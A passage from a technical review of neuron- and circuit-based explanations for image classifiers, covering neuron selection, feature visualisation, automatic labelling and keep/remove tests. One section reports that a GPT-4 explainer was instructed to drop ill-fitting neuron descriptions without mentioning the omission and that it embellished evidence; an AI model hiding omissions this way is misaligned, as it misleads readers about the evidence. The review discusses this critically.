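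Even so, the graph can reveal unexpected features. The graph for "tench", a fish, contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and most training photographs of tench show someone holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a venomous fish that people rarely hold, had no such detectors. Because Summit ranks channels by activation, the tench graph shows that the network detects hands but not how much they affect the prediction.

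### Keeping more neurons by grouping them

Grouping similar neurons can make a list easier to read without making it shorter. *NeurFlow* builds a graph of neurons, starting at the class logit and working backwards through the network. For each neuron already in the graph, called a parent, it finds the 50 image patches that activate the parent most. It uses integrated gradients on those patches to score the neurons in the layer before, and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. The limit of 16 applies to each parent, so the graph could have up to 16 × 16 = 256 neurons two layers below the logit.

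*NeurFlow* then groups the selected neurons by the visual features they share:

1. Divide each neuron's 50 patches into clusters that produce similar activations across the layer. A neuron that responds to both petals and wheels should get a cluster for each.
2. Average the activations within each cluster.
3. Compare the clusters of different neurons and put similar ones together.
4. Place two neurons in the same group if any of their clusters match. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features, can therefore belong to more than one group.

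In one example, ResNet-50 had mistaken images of other things for bees. The paper examined a layer with few groups, so the choice of layer was partly about readability. Three of the groups responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees respectively. Zeroing the petal group or the green-background group changed the prediction from "bee", while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference, so both groups evidently contributed to the mistaken predictions on these images.

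However, neurons that respond to similar features can have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found button detectors that looked alike, but some supported "remote control" and another counted against it. *NeurFlow* adds up the signed weights between groups, so weights of 3 and −3 would cancel and the group would look irrelevant. Grouping neurons by both visual feature and the sign of their weights would avoid this.

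The paper also tests how many neurons to keep per parent. On 50 classes, keeping 4 or 8 gave less stable accuracy than keeping 16 when the network used only the selected neurons. On ten classes, 20 and 24 gave nearly the same accuracy. Adding 50% more neurons to the 16 per parent had almost no effect on ResNet-50, but it improved GoogLeNet's accuracy by 25% in one late layer. Sixteen therefore seems to be enough for ResNet-50 but not always for GoogLeNet.

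The number of patches matters less. Across 50 random neurons, changing it from 50 to anything between 30 and 190 left an average of at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons the same.

### Filtering out connections that are hard to interpret

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) works forwards from a single image. It starts from neurons whose activation on that image is in the top 1% across the dataset, and builds a circuit from each one. Raising the limit to 10% produces more varied circuits, but they may be less relevant to the image.

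A neuron connects to one in the next layer if the pair passes two thresholds. Zeroing the earlier neuron must greatly reduce the later one's activation, and the two must share more of their most activating images than the average pair does. Kwon and colleagues added the second condition because strong connections between visually unrelated neurons are hard to interpret and may be spurious.

Two neurons can share few of their most activating images and still have a real connection. Suppose a detector of vertical lines feeds a detector of zebra stripes. If the line detector's most activating images show fences and bookshelves, the filter removes the connection even though the stripe detector depends on it. Early layers are likely to lose the most connections this way, because their general features feed into specific ones. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that setting this threshold too high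 could remove valid connections.

For connection strength, Kwon and colleagues use a statistical method that models the extreme values of a distribution. They tested it from the 60th to the 95th percentile. At the 95th percentile, zeroing the circuits in ResNet-50 lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66. Lower percentiles add neurons but did not lower the logit significantly further, so Kwon and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th, which also takes less computation.

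This result supports strict thresholds, but only for necessity. If removing a small circuit disables recognition of the image, removing a larger one can't do much more damage, even if its extra neurons normally contribute. Testing the network with only the circuit would show whether those neurons are needed.

A strict threshold can also make a circuit harder to understand. Kwon and colleagues note that such a threshold may split one concept across several circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits and displayed three, with four example images for each neuron.

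In one study, 33 participants gave the circuits an average rating of 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for how well they covered its different concepts. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. These ratings measure how plausible the circuits seemed to people. The study did not compare circuits of different sizes, so it doesn't show how many neurons people can follow.

### When a language model shortens the list

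In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) turn a list of neurons into a paragraph. Their system takes the k neurons with the highest LRP relevance, gets a short description of each, and notes where in the image it was active. GPT-4 then writes the explanation from these. They describe k as controlling the "brevity-detail tradeoff" and set it to 10, but report no tests of other values.

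The language model receives descriptions of ten neurons, but the text it writes may cover fewer. Its instructions are to leave out descriptions that do not fit the class, and never to mention the omission. The example in the instructions is "animal heads" for the class "dentist". Annotators compared the texts with the lists used to write them and judged that 44% of the texts left out important information.

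Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that some omission is expected because the instructions call for a short, readable summary. But omitting the details that fit the class least removes the most surprising evidence first, so a reader might never learn that a classifier recognises tench partly from hands in the image.

The language model can also reinterpret a neuron description that doesn't fit the class. One explanation for "volcano" mentions a detected "gusher of water" and adds that it could be interpreted as lava. This makes the text more convincing, but nothing in the list of neurons supports the lava interpretation. Printing the ten descriptions and their scores below the paragraph would let readers check what the language model left out or reinterpreted.

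The texts still convey useful information about the network. Annotators read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a labelled list. Zeroing their choices changed the prediction in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% with explanations from two other systems, and the effect grew as more of the chosen neurons were zeroed. The longer texts were rated harder to understand than one-line captions from another system, averaging 3.71 out of 5 for ease of understanding compared with 4.32, but readers found the captions much less convincing.

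### Settings based on tests and settings based on display

Most published settings come with a reason, but few of the reasons concern faithfulness. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2021) shows three items per layer in its graph for "pineapple" because people can't feasibly interpret a full graph with thousands of items. The items are clusters of activation patterns, not channels, and GPU memory had already limited the number of clusters in each layer.

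| Setting | Value | Reason given or test reported |
|---|---|---|
| *NeurFlow*: neurons per parent | 16 | Accuracy with only the selected neurons |
| *NeurFlow*: patches per neuron | 50 | Stable selection from 30 to 190 patches |
| Kwon and colleagues: connection strength | 90th to 95th percentile | Fall in the logit, redundancy and computation |
| Kwon and colleagues: shared images | Above average | Ease of interpretation |
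| Hohman and colleagues: share of activation | 3% | Shape of the distribution |
| Hohman and colleagues: share of PageRank | 7.5% per layer | Shape of the distribution |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues: neurons | 10 | Brevity against detail |
| Konforti and colleagues: clusters shown | 3 per layer | Size a person can interpret |

Only the first and third rows rest on measuring what happens to the prediction. The second shows only that the selection is stable.

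Measuring faithfulness does not determine the size of a selection either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose a threshold for language-model circuits based on circuit size and faithfulness, using validation data separate from the test data. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits transferred between conditions by at most 5.5 percentage points. When a wide range of sizes performs about equally well, it is reasonable to choose a size within that range for readability.

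Display limits do less harm when readers can change them. Summit has a slider that hides less important channels, so readers can start with a small part of a crowded graph and expand it. The slider can't restore channels that the earlier 3% and 7.5% cuts removed.

### What a short list hides

Many weak contributors can together outweigh the neurons on the list. If the top 10 of 512 channels each add 0.1 to the logit and the other 502 each add 0.01, the listed channels contribute only 1 of the total 6.02, or 17%. A final line such as "502 other channels: 83%" would show readers how much the list omits. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that even the smallest 10% of weights can significantly affect accuracy.

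Lists often omit neurons that count against the class. Kwon and colleagues set negative connection scores to zero, Konforti and colleagues draw arrows only for positive associations, and Wojciechowski and colleagues take the highest relevance scores rather than the largest absolute values. Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −4 to a class logit, for a total of 1. A list of only the two positive neurons would make the evidence for the class look strong and hide the −4 that nearly cancels it. *NeurFlow* selects by absolute value, so it can keep the third neuron, but readers need to see the neuron's sign to know that it counts against the class.

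Early layers may be missing from the short list because their neurons have small scores, because scores aren't comparable between layers, or because a filter for visual similarity removed their connections. A network without skip connections still needs its early layers, since everything the late layers receive passes through them.

### Showing the list with a curve

Short lists are still worth using despite these omissions. A person can look at the example images for five neurons and question each one, but is unlikely to do so for 200. Scores near the middle of a ranking are often too uncertain to justify their order, so a longer list may add more noise than information. Selecting more neurons also brought little improvement on the measures used in the tests by Kwon and colleagues and in the ResNet-50 tests in *NeurFlow*.

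A short list is misleading mainly when readers take it for the whole explanation. Plotting the class score against the number of neurons, with the displayed length marked, would show how much the list leaves out. One line would show the score when the network keeps only the top neurons, and the other the score when it loses them. For the four-neuron network, ranked in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the values are:

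| Neurons on the list | Logit with only these neurons | Logit without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.8 | 0 |

Adding neuron 2 doesn't change the first line but sharply lowers the second, so neurons 1 and 2 can substitute for each other. Someone who wants the shortest sufficient list could drop neuron 2, but anyone who wants to know what the prediction depends on should keep it. Readers couldn't see this redundancy from a list of the two neurons without the curves.

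## Showing what the selected neurons detect

A list such as "channel 485, channel 909, channel 1524" means little to a reader who can't see what each channel responds to. Explanations usually show this with photographs that strongly activate the neuron, synthetic images optimised to activate it, or text labels. These displays only show what makes the neuron respond, so even a convincing one isn't evidence that the neuron affects the class score.

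### The photographs that activate a neuron most

The simplest way to show what a neuron detects is to run the network on a large set of images and display the few that activate the neuron most. Cropping these images helps readers see which part matters. Zhao and colleagues find that part by covering a small area of each image with a patch, moving the patch three pixels at a time and recording how much the neuron's activation changes. Regions that cause larger changes when covered count more towards the final crop.

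The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly are real inputs, but they can't separate features that normally occur together. Almost every photograph of zebra stripes also shows the outline of a zebra, so the reader can't tell which of the two the neuron detects.

The top photographs may also come from another class. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on pedestrian crossings and 4 on zebras. If the dataset has at least nine photographs of crossings, a display of the top nine will show only crossings, even though the neuron's output of 4 may supply much of the zebra logit. Showing the top photographs from the class being explained beside those from the whole dataset would let readers see both.

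### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates the neuron strongly. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, write the search as

x* = argmaxₓ [L(x) − λ·R(x)].

L(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, or the sum of several neurons' activations. R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets its strength. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Yamauchi and colleagues use 512 steps.

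The search usually starts from random noise and ends at a nearby local maximum, so different starting noise can produce different images for the same neuron. If the neuron's output after its ReLU is zero on the starting image, its gradient may be zero too. The search then needs another target, such as the neuron's value before the ReLU.

Total variation, a common smoothness penalty, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, fine stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) have a total variation of 3, and a single edge (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for the stripes and 4 for the edge, and each pattern's score is this output minus λ times its total variation. With λ = 0.1, the stripes score 4.7 and the edge scores 3.9. With λ = 1, the stripes score 2 and the edge scores 3, so the picture shows the edge even though the neuron responds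 more strongly to the stripes.

Random shifts, or jitter, move the image slightly at each step. This removes patterns that activate the neuron only at exact pixel positions. Some methods also crop and resize the image at random.

Frequency limits constrain the waves that add up to form an image, from broad ones that form large shapes to fine ones that form detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). A method called MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of a typical photograph and optimises only the phases.

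The strongest restrictions come from generative models trained to produce realistic images, which limit the search to images the generator can make. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that this makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs of whole birds might add feathers and a branch to the picture for a beak detector.

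| Setting | What it may add to the picture or hide |
|---|---|
| Starting image | Which of several features appears |
| Smoothness penalty | Hides fine textures and favours broad shapes |
| Random shifts and crops | Hide features tied to exact positions, and may encourage repeated patterns |
| Fixed frequency magnitudes | Add the balance of coarse and fine detail found in photographs |
| Generative model | Adds whole objects, backgrounds and realistic lighting |

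The setting that produces the best-looking pictures may do worse on other measures. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, MACO's pictures of ResNet-50's classes looked more readable at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but ResNet-50 assigned 2.1% of the larger pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of the smaller ones.

### Steering synthesis towards real images

VITAL makes the activations in several layers resemble those that real reference images produce, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. For a class, it uses 50 random training images of that class as references. For a neuron inside the network, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, with at most one from each photograph.

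VITAL sorts each channel's values over all positions, for both the synthetic image and the references, and averages the sorted values across the references. It then penalises the squared difference at each rank. Suppose a channel has sorted values (9, 8, 8, 7) on the synthetic image and average sorted values (9, 2, 1, 0) on the references. The loss is (0 + 36 + 49 + 49)/4 = 33.5. It is large because the synthetic image repeats a feature at every position, while the references usually contain it once. The loss therefore discourages the repetition common in other methods' images.

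Sorting discards the positions of the values. Görgün and colleagues blame this kind of matching for lost local detail and unrealistic structure in some pictures, such as one of a Persian cat.

For inner neurons, VITAL multiplies the activations by their LRP relevance to the chosen neuron before matching them. This removes features that appear in the references but don't contribute to the neuron's response, such as the grass around a bird when the neuron detects beaks.

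Görgün and colleagues tested pictures of ImageNet classes on ResNet-50, the network the pictures were meant to explain, and on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

| Pictures | Classified correctly by ResNet-50 | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| VITAL with 20 references from other classes added | 99.9% | 47.3% |
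| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier method without fixed magnitudes | 21.3% | 6.7% |

CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures much more accurately than those of the other methods, but its accuracy depends heavily on the reference images. In the third row, adding 20 unrelated images to the references lowered CLIP's accuracy by 19 points without affecting ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate whether the references have put irrelevant content into a picture.

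A clear picture from VITAL may also include parts of the object the network doesn't use. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, Görgün and colleagues compared pictures made with and without relevance scores. The relevance-weighted picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, while people also look at parts such as the stem. In the supplement, they describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

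For 90 inner neurons in ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared each neuron's response to synthetic images with its response to the 50 photographs that activated it most. The AUC is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random photograph from that set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO are meant to maximise activation, but their images usually activated the neuron less than the photographs did. MACO's fixed magnitudes can't be the only reason, because the Fourier method doesn't use them.

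VITAL's result is better, but it builds its picture of an inner neuron from that neuron's top-activating patches, so the picture is closer to a summary of those patches than to independent evidence of what the neuron detects. If the patches show only one of the neuron's features, the picture will probably miss the others too.

### Can people use these displays?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether displays help people predict a channel's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel, so guessing would be right half the time.

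In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image (65% in the abstract), which is a reason to illustrate a neuron with more than one image.

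Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mostly concern how networks behave on natural images, which is a good answer for image classifiers. But the test still doesn't show whether people know which feature in the photographs causes the response.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by covering parts of photographs. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square over a different place, and were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a response, they should help participants choose correctly more than other photographs do.

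The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Crowd workers were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Without any examples, they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time. Synthetic images therefore helped a little compared with no examples, but there was no sign that they revealed causes better than photographs did. The researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

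Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the first task in a larger study of nine networks, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network, with accuracy of around 80%. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make neurons easier to understand, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet.

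These scores come from photographs that produce each neuron's highest and lowest activations. When the 2023 study instead used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply with photographic examples and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. People who can recognise the images that activate a neuron most may therefore understand little about how it responds to others. This matters for class-level explanations because a neuron can contribute to a class prediction without reaching its highest activations on images of that class.

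Görgün and colleagues later ran two studies of VITAL. In the first, 58 participants rated pictures and described them in their own words. The descriptions were closer in meaning to the correct class for VITAL's pictures than for those from MACO or DeepInversion. In the second, 42 participants answered multiple-choice questions about four class outputs and nine inner neurons. For the inner neurons, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The reported scores cover only synthetic images, so they don't show whether VITAL's pictures would work better than photographs.

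### When a synthetic image misleads

Zimmermann and colleagues note that *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualisations can mislead. One reason is that a network can process synthetic images differently from photographs.

A small circuit shows how this could happen. Let s measure stripes and f measure flowers, and let n be 0 on photographs and 1 on images that look synthetic. If K is larger than s or f can ever be, a neuron can compute

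a = ReLU(s − K·n) + ReLU(f + K·n − K).

On a photograph, n = 0 and the second term is zero, so the neuron outputs s and detects stripes. On a synthetic image, n = 1 and the first term is zero, so the neuron outputs f. A search that starts from noise has n = 1 at first, so it follows the gradient towards flowers. The resulting picture would show flowers, which have no effect on the neuron's response to any photograph.

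Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this circuit, but weaker versions could arise wherever synthetic images activate neurons that photographs rarely activate. In this example, showing the photographs that activate the neuron most beside the synthetic image would reveal the conflict. Natural-looking synthetic images are not necessarily more reliable, because a prior can make flowers look realistic without making them relevant.

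### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Text labels are quicker to read than images but need some measure of how well they fit the neuron. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares a neuron's activation map with regions that people have labelled in images. It first enlarges the map to the size of the labelled image and marks the positions where the activation exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold separately for each neuron so that only 0.5% of positions in the dataset exceed it.

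If M(x) is the set of marked positions in image x and C(x) is the set of positions labelled with a concept, the overlap score is

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ C(x)|.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A score of 1 means the two sets match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. *Network Dissection* counts a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

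This threshold is low enough that a neuron can pass it while matching its label poorly. Suppose a neuron's marked area covers 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The score is 400/3,600 ≈ 0.11, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though 60% of its marked area lies outside dogs and it misses 87% of the dog pixels. It may instead detect fur or noses.

The activation threshold also limits the scores of large concepts. If sky covers 20% of all pixels in a fully labelled dataset, a neuron whose marked area is 0.5% of the pixels can cover at most a fortieth of the sky, so its score can't exceed 0.025, however reliably it responds to sky. Whatever the thresholds, the method can only assign concepts labelled in the dataset.

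### Automatic text labels

Language models can supply a larger vocabulary for describing neurons without labelled image regions. Zhao and colleagues ask a GPT model for visual features of each class, then use CLIP to measure how well each phrase matches the neuron's top image patches. They label the neuron with the phrase that has the highest average similarity.

Averaging similarity across patches can produce a vague label for a neuron that responds to two things. For example, half of a neuron's patches might show dogs and half burritos. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog patches and 0.10 to the burrito patches, and the scores for "burrito" are reversed, both labels average 0.20. A phrase such as "soft and brown", with a similarity of 0.22 to every patch, would be chosen instead.

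Zhao and colleagues compared their labels with descriptions by five people and report high agreement, but they support this with examples instead of an accuracy score. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels more directly. An image generator creates images from the label, and if the label is accurate, the neuron should respond more to them than to control images. Görgün and colleagues took the AUC score they used for VITAL from *CoSy*.

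A label can pass a test with generated images even if it misidentifies what activates the neuron. For example, generated images of dogs will activate a neuron that detects fur, so the label "dog" will score well. Checking for this error would require images of other furry things and of dogs with their fur hidden.

### From critical neurons to a phrase

TEXTER, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues introduced in December 2025, combines several of these steps to explain one prediction:

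1. Score the neurons with integrated gradients from a zero baseline and select the top six.
2. Use MACO to synthesise a "concept image" that maximises the sum of their activations.
3. Convert the classifier's features for that image into CLIP's feature space, using a linear mapping learned from training images.
4. Compare the result with about 130 phrases that a language model and a vision-language model wrote for the predicted class, and show the three closest.

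In a ResNet, the first step reduces to multiplying each activation by its weight. The second step uses these scores only to choose the neurons. If one neuron can reach an activation of 50 and the other five can reach only 2, the concept image may mostly show the first neuron's feature, even if another neuron contributed more to the prediction.

For transformers, TEXTER adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. With the autoencoder, a vision transformer assigned 99% of the concept images to the originally predicted class, compared with 11% without it. ResNet-50 did better without the autoencoder (92% against 83%). High accuracy is partly a result of the method, because the search maximises the activation of neurons chosen for supporting the class.

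The evidence for the phrases themselves is weaker. One test compared them with TEXTER's own concept images, which favours TEXTER. Another used a segmentation model to find the image region each phrase describes, then measured the class score as that region was added to a blank image or deleted from the original. For ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.482 with random phrases from the same collection. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.280 and 0.300 respectively.

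Those differences are small, although TEXTER beat random phrases on all five networks. Random phrases are a fairly strong baseline because every phrase was written for a class the network had predicted in the image. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a missing concept can't appear in the explanation and that a plausible phrase may not reflect the evidence the classifier used.

### Neurons that respond to several things

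Görgün and colleagues show two polysemantic channels in ResNet-50. One responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and the other responds to mattresses and racing cars. A single name or picture for such a neuron is at best incomplete.

A few top images can easily omit one of the features a neuron detects. If a neuron outputs 8 to 10 on dogs and 6 to 7 on burritos, the top nine images will all show dogs, provided the dataset contains at least nine dog images. Even when both features activate the neuron equally strongly, the rarer one can be left out by chance. If 20% of the strongly activating images show burritos, a random selection of four will include none about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a selection of nine about 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

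Synthetic images don't reliably show both features when a neuron detects two. If the neuron adds its responses to the two features, the image that activates it most may combine them into something that looks like neither. If it takes the larger response, the image may show only one. VITAL can separate the features by clustering 1,000 patches and generating an image for each cluster.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates them by how the neuron's response arises. For each of the neuron's top images, it uses relevance propagation to measure how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributed to the response. It then groups images with similar contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. Suppose four earlier neurons detect fur, ears, wrapping and filling:

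| Image | Fur | Ears | Wrapping | Filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Burrito | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The two dog images fall into one group and the burrito into another. The images are grouped by contributions instead of activations, so a strongly active grass detector won't affect the grouping if it doesn't contribute to the neuron's output.

The groups still depend on the input images, so a feature that appears in none of them can't get its own group. Someone also has to choose the number of groups. K-means clustering, for example, always returns the number requested, so asking for two groups will produce two even when the neuron detects a single feature.

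Once the groups are separate, an explanation can show the group that resembles the class's images. For a dog breed, it would show the burrito channel with pictures of dogs' bodies and note that the channel also responds to burritos.

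## Testing whether the selected neurons account for the prediction

A thorough test of whether a set of neurons accounts for a prediction has six parts:

1. Keep only the selected neurons, to measure sufficiency.
2. Remove only the selected neurons, to measure necessity.
3. Repeat both steps with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer.
4. Measure the other classes as well as the chosen one.
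5. Use images that played no part in selecting the neurons.
6. Repeat the tests with a second replacement value, such as the mean instead of zero.

In their "ski resort" experiment, Bau and colleagues tested both keeping and removing the same 20 neurons, scored other scenes as well, and used separate test images. Many tests of neuron selections omit at least one of these steps.

### Keeping a set and removing it

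In the four-neuron network, keeping only neurons 1 and 3 gives a higher logit (2.5) than keeping only neurons 1 and 2 (2.0). But removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers the logit more, to 0.8. Removing neurons 1 and 3 leaves it at 2.3, because neuron 2 compensates for the loss of neuron 1.

| Pair removed | Logit, replaced with zero | Logit, replaced with mean on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
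| 3 and 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Average of all six pairs | 2.07 | 2.33 |

Removing a random pair of neurons leaves 2.07 on average, and so does keeping only a random pair, since keeping one pair means removing the other. Removing neurons 1 and 3 does less damage than removing a random pair, and keeping only neurons 1 and 2 preserves slightly less than keeping a random pair. Each pair does better than chance on the other test, so someone who ran only one test would dismiss a set that matters.

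Replacing neurons with their means instead of zero changes some of the comparisons. With zero, removing neurons 3 and 4 does more damage than removing neurons 1 and 3. With the means, the two removals do equal damage, because replacing neuron 4 with its mean changes nothing. Removing neurons 1 and 2 does the most damage of any pair with either value.

### Random sets and fresh images

Random sets need to have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, because removing the same number of neurons can do very different damage in different layers. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* tested the effect of zeroing a random share of the neurons after every convolutional layer of a face-recognition network. Zeroing 10% had a small effect, mostly in later layers. At 30% to 50%, the later layers distinguished faces much less well, while the earlier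 ones still performed about normally. At 70% to 90%, the network could no longer tell faces apart. The damage accumulates from layer to layer, so random removals across the whole network are not a fair comparison for removing 20 selected neurons from the last layer.

A researcher can turn the comparison into a significance test. If removing the selected set does more damage than removing any of 99 random sets, it ranks first out of 100, which would happen by chance 1% of the time.

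Random sets are often easy to beat, though. Removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 doesn't change its accuracy, so almost any set with a real effect will beat them. Some of the random neurons may not respond to the class. A harder comparison would use neurons from the same layer with similar average activations on the class, or the top neurons under a simple score such as gradient times activation.

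Testing on new images matters because the neurons with the largest measured effects tend to be ones whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose none of a layer's 512 neurons affects class accuracy, but measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The 20 neurons with the largest measured drops in accuracy will show an average drop of about 4 points on the images used to select them, and about zero on new images.

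### Classes that survive without their circuit

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) ran both tests for each class on networks trained by federated learning, in which several clients train copies of a network on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the copies' weights. The study used ten clients with very uneven mixes of classes. To find a circuit for each class, it attached an on/off gate to every convolutional channel and trained the gates to preserve the class prediction with few channels open.

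The table shows some results for a network with 448 such channels, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With only a class's circuit left in place, the network recognised at least 99% of that class's images in every case shown.

| Class | Channels in circuit | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 26 | 98.5% | 85.8% |
| Bag | 30 | 96.5% | 81.3% |
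| Shirt | 38 | 92.0% | 49.1% |
| Dress | 48 | 86.8% | 34.0% |
| Sneaker | 26 | 87.0% | 0.1% |
| Trouser | 19 | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The circuits for "ankle boot" and "bag" are therefore sufficient but far from necessary. The study attributes this to backup pathways, which a network can easily develop when the classes are simple to learn. Whether a class has backups also depends on the network. In a ResNet trained on the same pictures, removing the "ankle boot" circuit lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 0.2%.

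Accuracy on bags could also stay high without a backup circuit if the damaged network classifies almost every image as a bag. The study reports accuracy only on the circuit's own class, so its results can't rule this out. Counting how often the damaged network labels other clothing as bags would test this explanation, and searching the remaining channels for a second circuit that recognises bags would test for a backup.

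On CIFAR-10, removing the circuit left accuracy near zero for nine of the ten classes, while accuracy for "bird" fell from 82.1% to 28.0%. But three of the nine classes already had accuracy of 0.5% or less beforehand, so only the other six support the claim that the circuits are necessary. The study also did not test matched random removals, which would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from removing any 20 to 50 channels.

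### Scoring a circuit on its own class

The same CIFAR-10 network recognised no images of cats or deer, yet the circuits for these two classes recognised 100% of them. The study concludes that the network still contains working circuits that it fails to use. However, a circuit that labelled every image "cat" would also recognise 100% of cats.

The study has better evidence that the class information survives. Training a new linear classifier on the features from the network's second-to-last layer raised accuracy over all ten classes from 43.1% to 64.7%. The new classifier had to tell the classes apart, whereas a network can score well on cat images alone without doing so.

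A small example shows how a reduced network can gain accuracy on one class. Suppose a network has one neuron for stripes, s, and one for manes, m, and computes

zebra logit = 3s, horse logit = 2m.

| Photograph | s | m | Full network | Only the stripe neuron kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in sunlight | 1 | 1 | Zebra (3 against 2) | Zebra (3 against 0) |
| Zebra in shade | 0.5 | 1 | Horse (1.5 against 2) | Zebra (1.5 against 0) |
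| Horse | 0.1 | 1 | Horse (0.3 against 2) | Zebra (0.3 against 0) |

Keeping only the stripe neuron raises accuracy on zebras from 50% to 100% and lowers accuracy on horses from 100% to 0%. The stripe neuron does support the zebra prediction in the full network, but the improvement on zebras comes entirely from removing the evidence for horses.

Measuring accuracy on every class exposes this problem. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* zeroed the neurons selective for a category, such as faces or scenes, in seven layers and recorded the loss of accuracy for each category. *Task-specific CNN size reduction through content-specific pruning* pruned networks for one class at a time and then measured accuracy on all ten classes. Accuracy also rose for some of the other classes, such as vans and trucks, so a gain on the chosen class is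 not necessarily specific to that class.

### Selecting neurons by vote

Even a set that passes the keep and remove tests may depend on which images selected it. *Certified Circuits* addresses this with the repeated selection mentioned earlier. For ResNet-101, the candidates are the 3,840 channels at the outputs of the network's four main stages, and the procedure for each class is as follows:

1. Start with 50 images of the class and delete each one with probability p = 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
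2. Score the channels on the remaining images and keep the same top fraction in each layer. The main experiments score them by relevance.
3. Repeat these two steps 1,000 times, counting how often the selection includes each channel.
4. Include a channel if its probability of selection is above a threshold τ = 0.95, exclude it if its probability of being left out is above 0.95, and otherwise abstain.

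The counts only estimate these probabilities, so the last step uses a statistical test corrected for testing 3,840 channels at once. With the correction, a channel needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes. The final circuit contains only the included channels, and the test of sufficiency sets all others to zero, including those on which the method abstains.

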